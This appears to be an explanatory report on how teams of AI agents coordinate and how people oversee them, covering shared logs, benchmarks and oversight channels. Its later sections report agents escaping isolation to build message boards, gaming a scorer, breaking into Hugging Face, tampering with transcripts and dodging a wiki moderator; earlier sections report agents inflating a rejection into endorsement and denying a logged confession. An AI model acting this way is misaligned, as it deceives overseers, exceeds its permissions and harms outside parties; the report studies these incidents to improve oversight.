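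After every 40 actions, an agent in the Village decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a shorter version. The agent is therefore passing findings on to itself. Kozobarich observes that it keeps its conclusions but leaves out its doubts. A note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" may describe what was only a quick look, but the agent can't tell that when it reads the note the next day.

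One false claim grew with each retelling. The agents had built a web page that checks who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded it as evidence that their tool was useful and decided to mention it in all later messages. Eventually they told people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The agents relied on their summary of the email even though they could still read the original.

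Access to the original record doesn't always settle a dispute. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was one of them. When another agent pointed this out, Sonnet denied having written it. A third agent produced the timestamped logs, and Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologized for spreading unverified information. In another episode, the agents invented a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents decided to trust their own records, although those records were evidence only that they had searched.

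For supporters of shared records, the most worrying failure is a less obvious one that Kozobarich describes. The agents write guides for newcomers but don't show them to the newcomers, and they write down lessons but later learn them again. They can now search the Village's whole history, but this still makes little difference to what they do. An append-only log would keep these notes in better order, but it would help only if something made agents read them. Slack's investigation software does this by putting the Journal in every agent's prompt.

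The effect of newer models is hard to judge because the goals, the tools and the number of agents keep changing too. In the first season, four agents raised $2,000 for charity in 30 days. AI Village titled a May 2026 post "More capable AI, less money raised", though fundraising also depends on the donors. Kozobarich expects better models to forget less and invent less, but she doubts that they will fix failures that arise between agents, such as treating agreement as evidence, because an agent can go along with the group's mistake without making an obvious one of its own.

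## Whether a shared environment makes teams faster and more accurate

Mao and colleagues report that coding agents are faster and more accurate in DeLM (Decentralized Language Models), a system they built from a log and a task queue, than the same models working alone or under a lead agent. They instruct every agent to read the log when it starts, before taking up a new problem, before assembling its solution, and before submitting. In this way they try to prevent what happened in AI Village, where agents wrote notes that other agents rarely used.

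### How the log and the queue work

DeLM runs two or four agents at once, with no lead agent. Each works in its own copy of the files and submits its own complete solution. The log has three main types of entry:

- a FACT records a finding that observations support;
- a FAIL records an approach or theory that turned out to be wrong, or a defect in a shared result;
- a completion summary gives the result of a finished task and its limitations.

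FACT and FAIL entries have separate fields for the finding, the conditions under which it holds, and the evidence. Agents try to keep the finding within 400 characters and the evidence within 200, and put anything longer in an attached file. An agent reading the entry can compare that file with the original or copy it into its own workspace. DeLM doesn't overwrite local changes it can't account for, so the agent has to reconcile the two versions itself.

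The first agent to start reserves part of the job in the queue and posts tasks for the others. Any agent can then add tasks or claim open ones, but can hold only one unfinished claim at a time. The queue shows who owns each task, and the software tracks whether that agent is still running. If the owner stops early, an agent that needs the result can build it in its own workspace, so an abandoned claim does less harm than the forgotten locks did at Cursor.

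Agents in DeLM cannot change an entry, so an agent that finds a bug in a shared file adds a FAIL entry describing when the bug occurs, and a later entry supplies the corrected file. The failure stays open until an agent addresses it. Agents are instructed to address any failure that affects their own solution before they submit, which makes them less likely to rely on a false entry without seeing its correction. However, DeLM has no central checker to enforce this instruction.

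### From a failed guess to a repair

One of the published examples concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its `lambdify` function turns a formula into a Python function, but it left out the comma that Python requires in a tuple (a fixed list) with one item, as in `(x,)`.

The bug seemed most likely to be in the part of SymPy that prints Python code. The first agent changed that code, saw that the output stayed the same, and recorded this in the log. The second agent read the entry, looked elsewhere, and found that `lambdify` builds tuples in a different file without using the printing code. It recorded the exact line, and the first agent then found that a comma was missing there.

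The entry that saved the most work reported a failure. A subagent might have left it out if asked only for a cause and a fix. In another comparison on the same bug, agents found the fix with and without sharing, but sharing cut the cost from 40 cents to 13 cents.

Agents can also use each other's unfinished work. In a task about matching telecom records, one agent shared its matching program as soon as the program ran, before adjusting the settings. The second agent could then develop the next step on real output instead of waiting.

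The researchers chose both examples, but agents used the log heavily in general. Across 720 sessions, agents copied shared files 5,237 times, about seven times per session. In 80% of the sessions, the agent later copied a newer version of a file it had already copied.

### Results on long tasks

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from each of two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents work at a command line, for example to configure a system or write a program. In DeepSWE v1.1, they change large bodies of code. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code. The researchers also compared DeLM with AOrchestra, a research system whose lead agent creates specialized subagents.

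Each cell gives accuracy, average time and total cost per task:

| System | Terminal-Bench, Astra | Terminal-Bench, Opus | DeepSWE, Astra | DeepSWE, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex or Claude Code | 71.7%, 27 min, $9.01 | 81.7%, 131 min, $20.31 | 88.3%, 17 min, $9.40 | 71.7%, 50 min, $12.01 |
| The same with subagents | 71.7%, 20 min, $25.80 | 80.0%, 139 min, $30.88 | 90.0%, 16 min, $24.97 | 50.0%, 57 min, $19.83 |
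| AOrchestra | 70.0%, 26 min, $11.94 | 76.7%, 157 min, $24.22 | 83.3%, 18 min, $10.74 | 73.3%, 47 min, $12.11 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0%, 17 min, $13.65 | 93.3%, 65 min, $17.91 | 98.3%, 13 min, $16.83 | 88.3%, 33 min, $12.15 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7%, 13 min, $23.90 | 89.2%, 53 min, $29.98 | 90.0%, 12 min, $30.87 | 90.8%, 32 min, $24.49 |

Two DeLM agents were faster and more accurate than every rival in all four comparisons. With Opus they cost about the same as a single agent or slightly less, but with Astra they cost 52% more on Terminal-Bench and 79% more on DeepSWE. Mao and colleagues also report the cost per submission, which is half the cost per task for two agents. This understates the cost for a user who needs only one answer, because that user still pays for both agents.

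The waiting figures come from one Terminal-Bench task, which was to build a working model of an old game console. With Claude Code's subagents, the agents spent 44% of their combined time waiting. Four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times sooner. The task divides unusually well into a processor, graphics and sound, so it favors any system that lets agents work in parallel. Four Astra agents finished it 3.6 times as fast as one agent, compared with about twice as fast across all ten tasks.

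Some of the rivals' poor results also have little to do with logs. Claude Code with subagents scored only 50% on DeepSWE, mostly because runs timed out or ended without submitting code. Often the lead agent was holding back the final version while it waited for subagents, which Claude Code shuts down after ten minutes of continuous waiting. A longer limit might have prevented some of these failures.

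On ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. After two hours on ctags, one Claude Code agent passed 34% of the hidden tests, two DeLM agents passed 41%, and four passed 53%. On pandoc, the figures were 30%, 38% and 50%. These results cover only two programs. Four agents working for two hours also do eight hours of work in total, so the results show what a team can do by a deadline but not how efficiently it works.

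DeLM also had an advantage outside programming. On 125 questions that required evidence from several long documents, it beat the best rival by 3.6 to 5.7 points with each of four models. It did slightly worse on OOLONG, where agents must classify and count many entries, scoring 53.3% against 56.0% for a method that lets the model write code to do the counting. Combining the two methods scored 64.0%. Exact arithmetic is hard to do in a log written in ordinary language, and the teams in *Silo-Bench* also had trouble with it.

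### How many results lie behind the percentages

Each two-agent percentage in the table covers 60 scored submissions (ten tasks, three runs and two agents), and each four-agent percentage covers 120. Mao and colleagues don't state these totals, but they fit every DeLM percentage and the total of 720 sessions. Therefore, 51 of the 60 two-agent submissions with Astra passed on Terminal-Bench, and 59 of 60 passed on DeepSWE.

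The number of results behind the single-agent scores is unclear. Ten tasks with three runs each would give 30 results, but 71.7% of 30 is 21.5, and the number of passes must be whole. A score of 43 out of 60 would fit.

The samples are small, and the submissions aren't independent, because agents in the same run copy one another's files. Each task accounts for a tenth of the score, so DeLM's 13.3-point lead with Astra on Terminal-Bench could come from one or two tasks. Its results there had a standard deviation of 13.2 points over three runs, about as large as the lead. DeLM leads with both models and on both benchmarks, which makes its lead more believable.

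The choice of tasks also limits the result. Mao and colleagues picked Terminal-Bench tasks that took Codex with Astra 15 minutes to an hour, and DeepSWE tasks that took it at least ten minutes, because they expected a single agent to finish shorter tasks before coordination could help. The average Codex times in the list of chosen tasks match those in the comparison, so the same runs may have been used both to select tasks and to measure the speedup. If so, some tasks may have qualified only because Codex happened to be slow on those runs, which would exaggerate DeLM's speedup. This can't explain the results with Opus, which wasn't used to select tasks and gained more speed.

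SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, gives some evidence about shorter tasks. With the cheap model Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 55.3% of the tasks in about 90 seconds per task. Two DeLM agents, running on AOrchestra's software, solved 63.7% in 72 seconds at the same cost of 24 cents. Four agents solved 66.1% in 61 seconds for 47 cents. The number of tasks isn't given, so it's unclear how many submissions these percentages are based on.

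Larger teams weren't reliably better. When the team grew from two agents to four, accuracy on Terminal-Bench fell by 3.3 points with Astra and 4.2 with Opus. On DeepSWE it fell by 8.3 points with Astra but rose by 2.5 with Opus. Mao and colleagues attribute the fall on Terminal-Bench to each agent taking more of its solution from others in a larger team. That leaves more parts that may not fit together, and one faulty part can spoil several submissions.

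Reading also takes up more of the budget in a larger team. On Terminal-Bench with Astra, reading the log cost about $1.25 per task for two agents and $4.23 for four. The cost more than tripled, even though the entries were short, because there were twice as many agents and each had more entries to read.

### What happens without the log

Mao and colleagues removed one part of DeLM at a time and ran two agents on the Terminal-Bench tasks again to find out which parts mattered. A speed of 1 means the pair was as fast as a single agent.

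| Version | Speed with Astra | Speed with Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeLM | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents share results only after finishing a task | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Agents can't see what others are working on | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Agents send direct messages instead of using the log | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Removing any one part eliminated nearly all of the speedup. Hiding what the others were working on did the most damage, because two agents would claim overlapping work and notice only after both had spent time on it. This is good evidence that an agent needs to know what its teammates are doing as well as what they have found.

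Accuracy barely depended on these parts. The largest drops were 3.0 points with Astra, when messages replaced the log, and 3.3 points with Opus, when agents couldn't see one another's work, each about two submissions out of 60. The least accurate versions scored about 82% with Astra and 90% with Opus, compared with 71.7% and 81.7% for single agents. So most of the accuracy gain remained without the log.

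One possible reason is that DeLM's agents get much better instructions. Mao and colleagues tell them how to derive checks from the original task and how to measure performance, and tell them not to submit work with a known failure. For the subagent versions, they add only one sentence, an instruction to use subagents. Yet they describe coordination as the only difference between DeLM and its rivals. A single agent with DeLM's advice on checking might have closed part of the gap, but the experiments don't include one.

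### When a coordinator helps

DeLM's results might suggest that lead agents are a mistake, but a broader study gives a more mixed picture. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, instructions and total computing budget:

- independent agents, whose answers the software joins together without checking;
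- a centralized team, in which a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results;
- a decentralized team, whose members debate in rounds;
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some messages between the others.

They ran 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark. The models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, all of them older than the models in DeLM's main tests. The changes in this table are relative to one agent's score:

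| Kind of task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The centralized team did best on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news, a second can read a company's official filings, and a third can study its operations, while the lead agent combines what they find. To craft a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the wall. The team assigned each step to a different agent, although only the one doing the crafting was needed, and their messages used up the budget.

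Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralized teams by a factor of only 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. Across all the benchmarks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, a centralized team 53.7%, a debating team 52.3%, and an independent team 63.0%. A team with a lead agent that checks results therefore did clearly better than a team with no checking, but on average no better than a single agent or a debating team.

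Checking helped most when agents forgot something they had already established. Such omissions affected 24.1% of the independent teams' work and 8.3% of the centralized teams'. DeLM has no lead agent, so each agent must read the log and do this checking itself.

The best-supported finding is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well, and stop helping once it succeeds about 45% of the time. DeLM doesn't fit this pattern, because it improved on single agents that scored between 72% and 88% on the long tasks. The two studies' results conflict even on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where every team that Kim and colleagues tried did worse than one agent.

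Spending may explain part of the disagreement, because DeLM's total cost could rise with the number of agents, while the earlier study held the budget fixed. But on SWE-bench Verified, two DeLM agents cost the same as AOrchestra, so spending can't explain all of it. The earlier study also used older models and only 20 bugs per combination. None of its teams had a shared log, so the 45% threshold may apply only to the kinds of teams it tested.

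### Coding agents that can only talk

A log also lets agents inspect one another's work, which messages alone don't. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that lacked this ability. The two agents in a pair had different features to add to the same program. The features were compatible but usually involved editing the same code. Each agent worked in its own copy of the program, could see only its own instructions, and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested both features.

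The benchmark has 652 such pairs of features. In the solo version, one agent added both.

| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

In different places, the paper reports the loss from teamwork as 30%, 41% and about 50%. By these counts, pairs of agents solved fewer tasks than a single agent: 42% fewer with GPT-5, 45% fewer with Claude and 61% fewer with MiniMax-M2.

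Messaging didn't raise the success rate. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without it, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with it, though the difference was too small to matter. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and most models had fewer merge conflicts as a result. But the agents agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

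In one case, two agents had to add options to a function that groups items, such as users by city. The first option made the function distinguish "CA" from "ca" and was supposed to be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The second agent reported that the option was on by default, but neither noticed the mistake. The instructions probably contributed, because they told agents to agree on exact line ranges and avoid merge conflicts. Yan warned about a similar problem in the Flappy Bird example, but there the agents' decisions were unstated.

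Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. DeLM's attached files could help with the broken promises, because a teammate could open the file and check whether the code was there. A log is less able to fix the most common failure, ignoring what a teammate said, because the agent already had the information.

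Success fell further in larger groups, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four on a small set of 46 tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. This finding is about token use, not accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the first result. Total token use also kept rising as teams grew.

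*CooperBench* is only indirectly comparable with DeLM because it requires both agents' parts to work once merged, while each DeLM agent builds and submits a whole solution. *CooperBench* also tested models about a year older than Astra and Opus 5.5, and newer models may communicate better.

### No comparison with a human channel

These three studies compare logs, lead agents, debates and private messages, all in software built for agents. None of them tests the same agents on the same tasks in both a shared environment and a tool made for people, so they can't show whether a log is better than a Slack channel or an issue tracker.

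The closest test is the version of DeLM that replaced the log with direct messages. Mao and colleagues say it was slower because agents had no lasting record to return to, build on or correct. But public chat threads and issue trackers also leave a lasting record, and a tracker shows who is working on what, which was the information DeLM slowed down most without. The results are evidence against private messages, and they partly support using a team's task board as the common record.

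A fair experiment would give the same agents a log, an issue tracker and a chat channel in turn, with the same budget and the same instructions about what to record and when to read it. Otherwise, gains from better instructions could be mistaken for gains from a better channel. The experiment would also need to include people who have information the agents need, and count the time they spend supplying it. Agents on a benchmark get everything they need from the task and its files, so they lose nothing by never talking to anyone, but the college's fixer would miss the colleague's warning about the build script if it never talked to people.

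## Whether people can follow and stop what agents do in a shared channel

Nobody has to watch the agents during a benchmark. In ordinary use, someone has to notice when agents go wrong and stop them before they do damage. Supporters of chat channels think this is where chat is strongest, because the agents work in front of people. Effective oversight needs four things, and a channel can supply some of them without the others:

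1. A record of what the agents did exists.
2. People can open the record and understand it.
3. Someone reads it in time.
4. Someone who knows about the problem can stop the work.

Suppose the college's fixer misreads its task and is about to delete every old course schedule. A complete log won't prevent the deletion if nobody opens it before morning. A colleague who sees the fixer's plan right away can't prevent it either if only the absent administrator can stop the agent.

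The main kinds of channel compare roughly like this:

| Channel | Record | Who can read it | Read in time? | Way to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages between agents | Scattered across the agents' transcripts | People with access to the transcripts | Unlikely with many agents | The program that runs the agents |
| Log built for agents | Findings and failures in one place | People with access to the log | Only if a person or program has the job of watching it | The program that runs the agents |
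| Task board | The state of each task, but little of the work | The whole team | Changes of state, probably | In Symphony, moving the ticket |
| Chat channel | What agents post, but not what they do elsewhere | Everyone in the channel | Likely while there are few posts | In Claude Tag, a stop button |

A shared channel can give people a record of what agents do, but whether anyone reads it depends on their time and duties. People can stop an agent through the channel only if software connects the channel to the running agent. In Symphony, moving a ticket can stop an agent only because Symphony keeps checking the board. If someone deletes an agent's post from an ordinary chat channel, the agent keeps running.

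### An improvised message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a closed environment, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a store of software packages they all used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files up to July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got around OpenAI's restrictions, broke into some of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data.

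METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI published its own technical report.

Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer into passing them had a task they couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

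Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would accept. They didn't rely on these answers because they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The mistaken belief came from a published paper about the test, and newcomers picked it up from the board along with the useful discoveries.

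### How the agents divided the work

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board by asking for ideas about its impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. After about ten hours, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI asked to hide part of its name. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so it could take over.

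PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator. It noted that too many agents were duplicating work and decided to "build [a way to delegate], not own everything". It assigned agents to three lines of research into fooling the scorer, and while it was active it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. When the attack on Hugging Face grew, other coordinators took over and assigned agents to separate "lanes".

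This resembles the planners and subplanners that Cursor introduced after its agents with equal roles kept avoiding the hard work, except that here no person assigned the roles. The difference may come from training, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI meant the model to collaborate through an official tool, but its later review found that during training, agents had sometimes learned to use improvised channels even when the tool was switched off.

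The agents also made rules for shared work. An agent could own a file or a project, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a team's file disappeared. Only its owner was supposed to replace it, but the owner didn't respond. A teammate with a copy considered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing, looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, and announced a countdown to restoring the file. Nobody objected, so it restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and took charge of the file again.

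The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, too little time for anyone to reply. Another found that someone had overwritten its work even though it had asked everyone to hold off.

As the board grew, its main list became too long to read comfortably. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but no one used it. The next day a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first, and this time others copied it. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically.

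Agents that started with bare storage added addresses, owners and mailboxes, much as supporters of purpose-built environments would recommend. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time. But it finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much only distracted them. By July 13, the agents still hadn't found a general way past the scorer they imagined.

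### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the research depended on agents that were willing to fail their tasks. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use what the submission reveals about how the scorer treats that answer. Other experiments could permanently break an agent's task. METR calls these "self-risking experiments".

PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter. The recruiter looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part. One recruit promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that the recruit's own task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The recruit's reasoning suggests it gave in, but METR couldn't confirm this.

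Another volunteer announced a test that might crash it, and promised to report the result. Its transcript ends right after the test. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everybody not to repeat the test. The warning worked like a FAIL entry in DeLM's log, and it made the agents much more cautious about that kind of test.

These experiments show a problem with supervising agents one at a time. An overseer who looked only at the volunteer's task would see an agent ruin its own chances for no apparent reason. The messages explain the behavior, so the overseer has to compare the agents' transcripts as well as read each one.

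### What OpenAI's staff saw

The messages were on OpenAI's own systems, so a record existed and staff could reach it. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

- **May 12:** During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents start finding such notes the next day.
- **About May 26:** An internal team sees an agent using the improvised board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
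- **June 27:** A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop.
- **July 4 to 7:** The agents' heavy use makes the store unavailable. OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of it, replaces it, and restarts the tests.
- **July 8:** Agents find a new way to leave messages.
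- **July 11 to 13:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19:** An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to the agents again.
- **July 20:** OpenAI finds evidence that its agents carried out the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16.

Staff knew about the message board on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and had the chance to stop the run, but they judged that they didn't need to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to notice and act on several warning signs, but staff had noticed this one.

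The finding also seems to have been lost in a handoff between people at OpenAI, as happens in teams of agents. OpenAI admits that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or of what communication between the agents might mean. The company fixed the weakness that had let agents take control of the store, but didn't treat the agents' cooperation as a separate danger.

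After the restart, about eleven days passed between the first messages on the new board and the alert that led to the agents' discovery. That alert concerned account activity, not anything the agents had written. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's oversight didn't end the attack either. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

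OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, to more of its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given type, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page.

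OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company is judging its own system with hindsight. An earlier page might not have been enough, because people received the June alert and the run still continued. OpenAI now treats doubt as a reason to pause, which may be the more important change.

### Why the investigators relied on a model

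The board received a message or file about every six seconds for five days. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people couldn't read all this in the six days they spent at OpenAI.

Even single messages were hard to understand. The agent that started the board wrote "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that the bug in its task had no effect it could use and it wanted suggestions. Other agents often understood such fragments immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks. An ordinary reader might recognize the English words and still not know what the agents were planning. In its developer guide, Slack asks agents for readable plans and short updates, but these agents weren't writing for people.

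METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

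The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent reviewing the case suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

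The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, so some of the agents METR was investigating were copies of the model it used to investigate them. METR found no case in which the model lied about the evidence, but can't rule this out. It expects that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' mistakes, but says it could not have investigated at that speed without the agents.

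Some of the attackers had also tampered with the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, a tool's recorded output didn't match what had happened. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, whereas METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Neither report explains the difference. Every later check is weaker if agents can change their own record, which is a strong reason to keep the log where no agent can edit it.

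The investigation has other limits:

- OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to a fixed list of questions, which left out the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI responded.
- The investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the activity.
- The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and the agents also communicated in a few other places.
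- OpenAI could remove nonpublic information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from agents' reasoning, though METR reports that it lost nothing important to its conclusions without noting it.
- METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

The investigators could trace nearly every message they checked to the agent that wrote it, so the size of the group is fairly certain. The agents' motives are less certain. An analysis agent labeled 97 out of 100 agents as having joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, but METR had no time to check those labels carefully.

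### Eighteen thousand posts on a public wiki

If people had been able to read the board from the beginning, someone might have raised the alarm. A second case, in which agents posted on the public internet, gives some idea of how much difference that makes. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that researchers from the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, found about 18,000 posts by agents. Most were on DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German site that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade.

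The agents had timed research tasks, usually with five questions. They were allowed to read web pages but not write on them, and they got around this restriction. Many received questions that another agent had already answered. An agent might have about 15 minutes for its first question but only 65 seconds for a later one, so an answer already on the wiki was valuable. The agents also tried to learn the next questions from one another.

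Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first lists of links on DSEwiki to May 24. A moderator noticed them and cleaned up on June 2. On June 16 the agents' activity increased sharply, and they made about 13,000 edits in the next week. When the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet.

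The moderator couldn't delete pages as fast as the agents created them. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports roughly 100 deletions and 400 new pages per day, a net gain of about 300 a day, or 1,500 over the five days of the contest. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times. The activity stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a few edits on July 1 and 2. According to Mynavi News, the repairs took about five weeks.

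The wiki met the first three conditions for oversight. It kept a history of the edits, anyone could read them, and a person did read them nine days after the agents arrived. But that person took the posts for spam and had no power over the agents that wrote them. When someone deleted a page, the agents lost an answer or two, but only the company running the agents could stop them.

At first, the researchers had to infer which company that was. Many agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and the edits came mostly from cloud computers of a kind OpenAI uses. On June 21, the wiki also received visits from network addresses registered to OpenAI. The agents stopped a day later, so the researchers suspect OpenAI's employees intervened. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they could see what the agents posted but not the reasoning behind it.

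On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The article, by Reuters, adds that OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks. OpenAI hasn't confirmed why the agents stopped in June. If employees visited the wiki that month to investigate, some people at the company knew much earlier than the article reports.

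Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement, in which OpenAI says it considered the case similar to incidents it had already described. OpenAI also says that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting such behavior, and promises a framework. The researchers think the wiki agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, partly because the wiki agents needed the web for their tasks, while the others weren't supposed to have internet access.

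The public record was more useful afterwards. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history and published the data. Willison turned the data into a searchable database on the day the story broke. Neither needed OpenAI's permission, whereas METR needed an invitation and could publish only what OpenAI agreed to release. In this case, openness let outsiders hold the company to account, but it didn't help anyone stop the agents sooner. The researchers published their findings on September 4, more than ten weeks after most of the activity had ended.

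People have a better chance of following and stopping what agents do in a company's chat channel than on a forgotten wiki. In Anthropic's public-by-default channels, readers know the project and can tell a strange post from a normal one, and Claude Tag gives them a button that stops the agent. Although the wiki case isn't evidence against this arrangement, it suggests that public visibility is a weak safeguard unless the people who see an agent's activity also understand it and can stop it.

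### When there is too much to read

Even attentive colleagues can follow only a limited number of agents. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent posted one short update per hour, a person who spent five seconds on each update would read 720 an hour, so about 42 people would have to read without a break to see every update once. Batching the updates would reduce interruptions, but someone or something would still have to decide what to leave out. Human review of merged code has already declined after a much smaller increase in volume.

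At this scale, software has to do most of the reading. Supporters of purpose-built environments reply that software can check a structured log more easily than a chat. If every entry lists its author, task and type, a simple program can raise an alarm when an agent works on a task it never claimed, or when two agents meant to work separately start exchanging entries. Chat posts lack these fields, so a language model would have to interpret them first.

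METR's investigation gives this argument some support. The agents began their messages with the same two letters, which let the investigators separate about 1.2 million entries from some 19 million others in the package store. The investigators then used simple text patterns to sort 93% of those entries by type. Most of the entries were only fragments of files, so the 93% overstates how well the method worked on messages. Still, it identified about 19,000 questions and requests and nearly 4,000 messages about coordination. Someone who had known about the board in July could have used a program to count these messages as they arrived.

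Labels help people sort messages, but the agents choose the labels, and a label doesn't show whether the plan in a message is acceptable. A finding can have the right type, an owner and attached evidence and still describe how to get into someone else's system. The investigators needed a language model to interpret the plans.

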